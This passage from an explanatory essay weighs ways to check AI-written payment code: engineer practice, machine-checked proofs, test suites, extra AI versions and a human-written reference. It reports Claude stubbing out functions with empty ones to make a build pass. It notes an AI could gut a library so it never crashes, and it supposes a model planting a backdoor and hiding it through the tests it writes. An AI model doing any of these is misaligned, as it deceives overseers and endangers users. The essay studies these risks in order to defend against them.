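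A stable module can still provide good practice if newcomers start by writing their own complete version from the specification, without looking at the existing one. Each could do this in their first month, then run the two versions against each other on a million payments. Every difference would reveal either their own mistake or, occasionally, a fault in the reference. This kind of feedback is hard to get in ordinary programming, where a mistake may go unnoticed for years. The exercise takes about 20 days, raising each person's practice from 28 days to 48, and the bank can discard the result instead of maintaining it.

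Engineers should rotate only from the reference to the production code, because anyone who has read the production code can no longer write the reference. The bank could start new engineers on the reference for a few years, then move them to reviewing the AI's code and answering alarms. By then they would have worked out every rule themselves, which should make it easier for them to notice a missing refund. While they work on the reference, an experienced author should check their edits.

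A bank with 200 engineers and three working on the reference implementation would have only 1.5% of its engineers on it at any time. Three people are too few to cover nights and holidays, so other engineers will have to handle many of the failures.

### Other ways to keep people in practice

Nobody appears to have compared the available methods in an experiment. The ratings in the table follow from what people actually do in each.

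| Method | Writing code | Understanding the production system | Diagnosing under pressure | Judging AI output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maintaining a reference | Yes | Its rules only | No | No |
| Incident drills | A little | Yes | Yes | If the drill includes bad AI advice |
| Periods without AI | Yes | Yes | Only by chance | No |
| Close review | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Rewriting a module and discarding it | Yes | Its rules only | No | If engineers then study the AI's version |

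For an incident drill, the bank plants a fault in a copy of its production system, switches off the AI tools and times how long its engineers take to find the fault. Four half-day drills a year for ten engineers take 20 engineer-days, fewer than the reference needs, and train all ten in the task that matters during an outage. If the same kind of fault took 40 minutes to find last year and takes two hours now, the bank has direct evidence that their skill has declined, which a reference can't provide. As with Bainbridge's simulators, the organisers can only plant faults they have thought of. Some drills should leave the AI on and give it an outdated document, as in the Amazon case, to see whether anyone questions its advice.

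Periods without AI, such as one day a week, let engineers practise on the system they are responsible for. But the Polish doctors also alternated between assisted and unassisted work, and this may not have protected their skills. A ban on AI during these periods is also hard to enforce. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot, with stricter warnings, about 25% did. Shen and Tamkin then changed recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check compliance. Employees with a deadline may be just as tempted to use AI.

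Close review is already part of most engineers' work, so it is the easiest practice to introduce. InfoQ's *Rigorous Yet Sustainable Human Reviews in the AI Era* reports a conference talk by Artie Shevchenko, who compares careful review to a muscle that people can train but also exhaust. Shevchenko finds that flaws in AI-written changes are harder to spot because the code looks plausible, and considers the volume of code the main difficulty. Review may also be limited in what it can teach if people learn to find errors mainly by making and correcting their own.

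O'Reilly recommends testing reviewers' understanding of a critical change by having the AI write a structured explanation with questions. One engineer's rule is not to submit AI-written code without passing a five-question quiz on it. By practitioners' own accounts, this and two other techniques together add roughly an hour to each critical change. Active questioning was also associated with high scores in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, although only two people followed the pattern closest to this one. But the AI also writes the explanation, so if it misreads a rule, an engineer can pass the quiz by learning the same mistake.

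For larger changes, Shevchenko suggests something close to writing a module and discarding it. The engineer first codes a rough version by hand, called a spike, then gives it to the AI with the specification and reviews each improvement the AI proposes. This way, the engineer understands the problem before seeing any AI code. But the production version is built from the spike, so the spike can't serve as an independent reference. A bank that wants its engineers to practice but doesn't need a second version for comparison would probably do better with spikes and drills than with a permanent reference.

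### Whether the skills are still worth keeping

All of these methods assume that the bank will keep needing people who can work without AI. A memo from Amazon's senior engineers, which the company published in October 2026, seven months after the outages, gives reason to doubt this (Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*). The engineers are certain that AI will be at the centre of software engineering, and they tell colleagues who don't yet use it every day to start as soon as possible. They prefer to judge engineers by long-term outcomes rather than by the tools they use. By that standard, a week of writing code by hand is worthwhile only if it leads to fewer or shorter failures, and it takes time away from learning to direct AI well.

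The colonoscopy study prompted the same objection. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre noted that AI still spotted more cancers overall, so some people would ask why it matters if doctors' own skills decline. The expert replied that a biased AI could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale if nobody supervises it.

Programmers have given up skills before without much harm. Few can still write the machine instructions their compilers produce. But a compiler translates a precisely defined language. An AI interprets rules written in ordinary words and may interpret the same rule differently next month, so somebody still has to know what the bank meant by "payments in one day".

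That is a good argument for keeping people who understand the rules and can recognise a wrong result, but a weaker one for keeping people who can write the function themselves, unless they learn those other skills by writing it. Shen and Tamkin's results on finding errors suggest that writing code helps, but the people who questioned the AI closely also learned well.

One way to decide is to treat the cost of practice as an insurance premium. Suppose the bank spends 36,000 euros a year keeping three people in practice. Once in ten years, it has a failure that its AI tools cannot diagnose, and the practised engineers end it ten hours sooner than anyone else could. The bank has then paid 360,000 euros to save ten hours, which is worthwhile if an hour without card payments costs more than 36,000 euros. If AI improves until such a failure happens only once in a hundred years, the threshold rises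 to 360,000 euros an hour, and far fewer organisations could justify the expense.

No one has published figures on how often such failures occur or how much sooner practised engineers would end them. If a bank's engineers lose the skill while it waits for better figures, rebuilding that skill may be slow. For a team that no longer understands its own system, O'Reilly suggests assigning one or two senior engineers to the problem full time and pausing new features for two or three quarters. To do this, the bank must still be able to find senior engineers who learned the skill.

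## Proofs, test suites and a second AI version as alternatives

A bank that keeps its engineers in practice with drills needs a permanent reference only if the reference catches errors that cheaper checks would miss. AI has made those checks cheaper too. It can write machine-checked proofs, translate a large program and revise the translation until it passes the old tests, and produce ten more versions of a short function for a few cents.

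### Proofs for 123 open-source libraries

Until recently, a machine-checked proof of their code took more work than most projects could manage. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years, ten times the effort of building it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

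The project skipped the slow job of writing down what each library should do, and reused existing tests instead. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Each has at least one harness, a short program that feeds the fuzzer's random bytes to the library's functions. Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain how the project turned a harness into a theorem:

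1. A compiler combines the library and the harness into one program for RISC-V, a type of processor that is relatively easy to model. For code in C and C++, it adds checks that make the program crash as soon as it misuses memory.
2. Theorem's software combines the compiled program with mathematical models of the processor and of Linux. It then generates the statement that the program never crashes.
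3. Claude writes a proof in a language called Rocq, and Rocq's checker accepts or rejects it.
4. If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The software generates a new statement for the patched program, and Claude proves that one.

An AI could exploit the last step by rewriting the library so that it does nothing and therefore never crashes. To discourage this, the project penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and audited every patch.

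The finished proofs cover 239 harnesses and show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. Some harnesses also check results, for instance that decompressing compressed data returns the original, and the proofs cover those checks as well. Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way. Some appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzers are unlikely to reach.

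The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Hardly anyone needs to read them, because the checker verifies them. This is an advantage over AI-written code, which human reviewers can't keep up with because there is so much of it.

The theorems apply only to single-threaded programs that contain all their libraries in one file, and they do not cover faulty hardware. Some of these limits may not last long. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

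### Choosing what to prove

Lim and colleagues argue that a fuzzing harness is a poor statement of what a library should do, because it usually calls the functions in one fixed order. In their example, a small library reads data in pieces. The harness opens a stream, reads from it once and closes it, and a proof shows that this sequence never crashes. But the read function limits each request to the stream's total size instead of the amount left, so a program that asks for 40 bytes twice from a 64-byte stream reads 16 bytes past the end. Reading twice is normal use, so the library has a serious fault even though the proof is correct.

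Lim and colleagues' remedy is a broader harness that tries every permitted sequence of calls. They used AI agents to write such harnesses for 29 libraries, then checked them by hand. The resulting theorems are harder to prove because each proof must cover sequences of any length, and the team has published them as open challenges.

Even the broader theorem would be of little use to the bank. Declining a total of exactly 500 euros and ignoring refunds are both errors that leave the program running normally, so a proof that it never crashes would still succeed. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that such errors, called logic bugs, rarely cause the kind of failure that automated tools detect.

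To rule them out, somebody has to state the payment rule itself. For a payment *p* after a day's history *H*, the statement might be

authorise(*H*, *p*) = yes if and only if total(*H*) + *p* ≤ 500.

Trying to prove this would expose the missing equals sign without any tests. But somebody also has to define total(*H*), and if they leave out refunds, the proof can still succeed.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) conclude in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to the specification and the model. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the payment example supports it. They also note that people can run a formal model as a reference for fuzzing, as Amazon does with its Lean model of Cedar. For a short rule, the statement to prove and the reference may be almost the same text. The bank would then still need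 people to write that text, but it would get a proof as well as a comparison.

The formal description used in a proof needs testing too. OpenNET reports that Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how Python behaves. More than 1.7 million random programs then ran on both the new interpreter and CPython, the standard implementation, which people had largely written before AI could help. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the other 850 or so involved known edge cases. The proof could not show that the formal description matches Python as people use it, so CPython was still needed as a reference.

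A proof also depends on the software underneath it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses. The proof assumed that the runtime was correct.

### Bun's million assertions

Test suites already exist for most important software, and they can be very large. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used an unreleased Claude model to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports these figures:

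| | |
| --- | --- |
| Original code | 535,496 lines of Zig, without comments |
| Lines added by the translation | 1,009,272 |
| Time until the team merged it | 11 days |
| Cost at Anthropic's public prices | About $165,000 |
| Sumner's estimate without AI | Three engineers for about a year |
| Tests on Debian Linux | 60,624, with 1,386,826 assertions |
| Tests skipped or deleted | 0 |
| Known regressions by 8 July | 19, all since fixed |

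The plan depended on the tests being in TypeScript, so the same suite could check both versions. About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each change, one copy wrote the code and at least two others looked for reasons it was wrong, seeing only the change and not the author's reasoning. Early on, when told to make the code compile, Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. Sumner corrected this by changing the reviewers' instructions, and also confirmed before merging that the tests were really running.

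In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, questions whether a test suite that missed so many bugs in the Zig code is good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Neither writer is neutral, since Anthropic owns Bun and Kelley's relationship with Bun's developers had broken down.

Kelley is right that the tests could not show that the new code was correct. Many of the old bugs involved memory that the program released too early or never released, often in unusual sequences of events that the tests did not cover, so the same tests could not show how the translation behaves in those sequences. Rust's compiler partly makes up for this by rejecting many such errors, except in blocks marked "unsafe", which contain about 4% of the new code. Sumner also read much of the translation beside the original, though nobody could have read all of it in 11 days.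 A translation only has to be as good as the old program to be worth using. By Sumner's count, the new version fixes 128 bugs that users can still reproduce in the old one. That compares well with 19 regressions, but both figures include only the bugs found so far.

Sumner explains four of the regressions in detail, and they show what another kind of check might have added:

| What went wrong | Cause | What could have exposed it |
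| --- | --- | --- |
| Live page updates broke in some React projects | Rust removes debugging assertions from release builds, including a function call that Claude had left inside one | Running the released versions of both programs on such a project |
| Some text files crashed the program | The Zig code ignored an odd byte at the end of UTF-16 text, but the Rust function stopped with an error | Random UTF-16 files, about half of which would have an odd length |
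| Very large projects ran out of room for long filenames | Claude left in a temporary value, which cut the limit from 8.4 million names to 270,272 | A test with more than 270,272 long filenames |
| The package name "oxfmt" appeared as "oxfmtr" | The program looked for colour codes after inserting the name instead of before | Comparing the exact screen output |

Running the old and new versions on varied inputs would probably have found the UTF-16 crash within minutes. It would have been much less likely to find the filename limit, because few input generators produce projects that large. The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one error that Claude had copied from the Zig code. Comparing the two versions on ordinary projects would not have found that error, since both contained it.

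Bun's old Zig code could have served as a reference, but version 1.3.14 was the last release written in Zig. Willison (2026) dates the first stable Rust release, Bun 1.4, to late August. Like Ladybird's deleted C++ code, the old release becomes less useful as a reference with every new feature.

The bank could use a test suite in the same way, at almost no cost, whenever an AI rewrites its authorisation function. The human-written reference would then cover the combinations that nobody listed.

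### More answers from the same AI

The bank can also ask the AI to write the function again and see whether the two programs agree. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, call the resulting disagreement "incoherence". They define it as the probability *I* that two programs from the same model give different outputs on a random input. The error rate *E* is the probability that one such program gives a wrong output. When two outputs differ, at least one must be wrong, so

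*I* ≤ *E* + *E* = 2*E*.

If the bank sees the programs disagree on 4% of inputs, the AI's average error rate is therefore at least 2%, and the bank can work this out without knowing the right answers. The argument assumes that the specification allows only one answer. It would fail for the angle test in the anti-missile experiment, where two defensible readings give different results.

Valentin and colleagues tried this with 16 models on HumanEval and MBPP, two of the collections of short Python problems that Dristi and Dwyer used. They took ten programs for each problem and ran them on 1,000 generated inputs. On average, the programs disagreed on 66% of the HumanEval problems where the model made errors, and on 69% of the MBPP ones. For one model, GPT-4o, the researchers also varied the number of programs:

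| Programs for each problem | Flawed problems detected, MBPP | Flawed problems detected, HumanEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40% | 33% |
| 5 | 64% | 58% |
| 10 | 72% | 70% |
| 25 | 77% | 83% |
| 50 | 81% | 82% |

Ten programs cost about 2 cents per problem. Making the model's output more random raised detection on MBPP from 54% to 81%, while using 100 times as many test inputs added only about six percentage points. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the problems are much simpler than a bank's payment rules, so the percentages may not apply to newer models or more complex code.

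Agreement was weaker evidence. On MBPP problems where all the programs agreed, they were still wrong on 19% of inputs on average, compared with 30% across all MBPP problems. For HumanEval, the figures were 5% and 11%.

A short calculation shows why some errors survive. Suppose the production version ignores refunds, and a share *a* of the AI's attempts would do the same. The chance that at least one of *k* further attempts gets refunds right, and so exposes the mistake, is

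1 − *a*ᵏ.

If 30% of the AI's attempts ignore refunds, nine more attempts will almost certainly expose the error. If 99% do, all nine will repeat it 91% of the time. A reference written by engineers who make that mistake one time in five would expose it 80% of the time. So it makes sense for the bank to ask the AI for extra versions first and save its engineers' time for critical functions on which those versions agree.

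Some tools also use agreement to choose an answer. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that generates many programs, partly by rewording the request in 18 ways, such as reversing the order of its sentences or adding a joke. The tool runs the programs on fuzzed inputs, divides them into two groups by behaviour, and picks the most typical program from the larger group. This improved results for all four models tested. But like any majority vote, it fails when most programs share a mistake.

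An older project, *Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024), used extra AI versions to catch errors introduced by the compiler. A language model rewrote 30 C functions from cryptography and multimedia software, and a separate tool proved that 234 of the rewrites behaved exactly like their originals. The final program runs several versions of a function and stops if they disagree. Because the versions are equivalent, they all contain any mistake in the original function, so a disagreement points to the compiler. In one case, the Clang compiler had turned correct code into a program that printed −1 instead of −3.

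The models in that work are long out of date, but proving equivalence may be more useful now. If engineers write the reference and an AI proves that the production version always gives the same answer, the bank no longer has to rely on its test inputs being varied enough.

### Rebuilding a program from its behaviour

A second AI version can start from the existing program instead of the specification. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, an AI has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. It gets the documentation and some example tests, and can run the original any number of times. To succeed, it must match the original's output exactly on every test, including hidden tests, which make up 34% of the total on average. The leaderboard uses 15 of the larger programs, each in two programming languages, and allows seven days and 10 billion tokens for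 each attempt.

AI models have rebuilt several of the benchmark's programs perfectly. They had probably seen the original code in training, since most of it is public, but memory alone does not seem to explain the results. The models succeeded on some programs that they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on others that they apparently had.

This is useful for replacing an old program that nobody maintains, but it is a very weak check on the original, because a perfect copy repeats the original's errors. A bank that wants a second AI version for finding errors should give the AI the payment rules and withhold the production version's outputs.

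### Faults that an AI might plant

The best remaining argument for human authors is that every AI version might contain the same faults. AI-written programs already share many accidental mistakes. Worse, a model might add the same harmful fault to everything it writes, perhaps because an attacker tampered with its training. If the same model also writes the tests and reviews the code, it could keep the fault from being caught at either stage.

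Programmers have faced a version of this problem since the 1980s. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack on compilers in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is itself a program, usually compiled by an earlier copy of itself, and Thompson took advantage of that:

1. The attacker changes the compiler's source code so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
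2. The attacker makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles its own source code, it adds both changes to the new compiler.
3. The attacker compiles this source code once and installs the result as the system's compiler.
4. The attacker deletes both changes from the source code.

Anyone who now reads the source code of the compiler or the login program will find nothing wrong. But if they use the installed compiler to build a new one from the clean source, the new compiler will contain the attack as well.

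David A. Wheeler showed how to detect this with a second compiler, in a 2005 paper and a later doctoral dissertation. The method is called diverse double-compiling. Let *S* be the compiler's source code, *A* the installed compiler under suspicion, and *T* a compiler from a different origin:

1. Compile *S* with *A*, and check that the result is identical to *A*. A tampered compiler passes this test, because it reproduces its own tampering. The step only confirms that *S* is the right source code and that compiling it gives the same result every time.
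2. Compile *S* with *T* to get a new compiler, *B*. Its machine instructions will differ from those in *A*, because *T* translates code in its own way. But if *A* is honest, *A* and *B* do the same job, since both came from *S*.
3. Compile *S* with *B* to get *C*.
4. Compare *C* with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* has not been tampered with, *A* and *B* must produce the same output from the same source code, so *C* is identical to *A*. If *A* contains Thompson's attack, *C* will lack it and the two will differ. *T* can be slow and even have faults, provided that they do not affect how it compiles *S*, but it must not contain the same attack.

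A human-only reference would serve as *T*. It must be free of any fault planted in the AI's version, but it need not be better overall. Asking the suspect model for a second version would be like using *A* to check *A*.

The comparison with Wheeler also shows a weakness in the argument for human authors. Wheeler could compare whole programs because *A* and *C* should be identical. Two separately written payment functions are never identical, so the bank has to compare their answers on particular payments, and these tests may never trigger a planted fault. The reference therefore reliably protects only against faults that ordinary payments, or the generator's payments, happen to trigger.

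A proof that the two versions agree on every input would close that gap. The suspect AI could even write the proof, because an independent checker decides whether it is valid. People would have to control the reference, the statement to be proved and the checker. The proof should also be about the compiled program, as in the 123-library project, or the compiler could still introduce an attack like Thompson's. Such proofs are probably practical only for small functions now. Amazon, which has plenty of experience with proofs and AI, still compares the Rust and Lean versions of Cedar by testing.

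Wheeler's method doesn't require a human author either, only a different origin. A model from another company might be enough if the bank could be sure that the two models had not picked up the same fault. That is hard to know when companies do not publish their training data and models learn from much of the same public code. With a reference that people wrote without AI, the bank can at least say who wrote each line. One of those people could be dishonest, but a fault they planted would escape the comparison only if the AI's code had the same fault.

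| Check | What it catches | What it relies on | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof that the program never crashes | Crashes and memory errors on every input within its bounds | The harness, the model of the machine and the proof checker | Wrong answers |
| Proof of the payment rule | Every departure from the stated rule | The rule as stated, the model of the machine and the checker | Mistakes in the rule, such as leaving out refunds |
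| Test suite | Errors in the listed cases | The expected outputs | Cases that nobody listed |
| More versions from the same AI | Mistakes that the AI makes only some of the time | At least one version being right | Mistakes that the AI nearly always makes, and faults it plants every time |
| A version from another company's AI | Some mistakes peculiar to one model | The two models having different weaknesses | Mistakes that the models share |
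| Human-only reference with differential testing | Mistakes that the engineers did not also make | Separate authors and varied inputs | Shared mistakes, and faults that no tested input triggers |
| Human-only reference with a proof of equivalence | Every difference between the two versions | The reference, the model of the machine and the checker | Mistakes that both versions contain |
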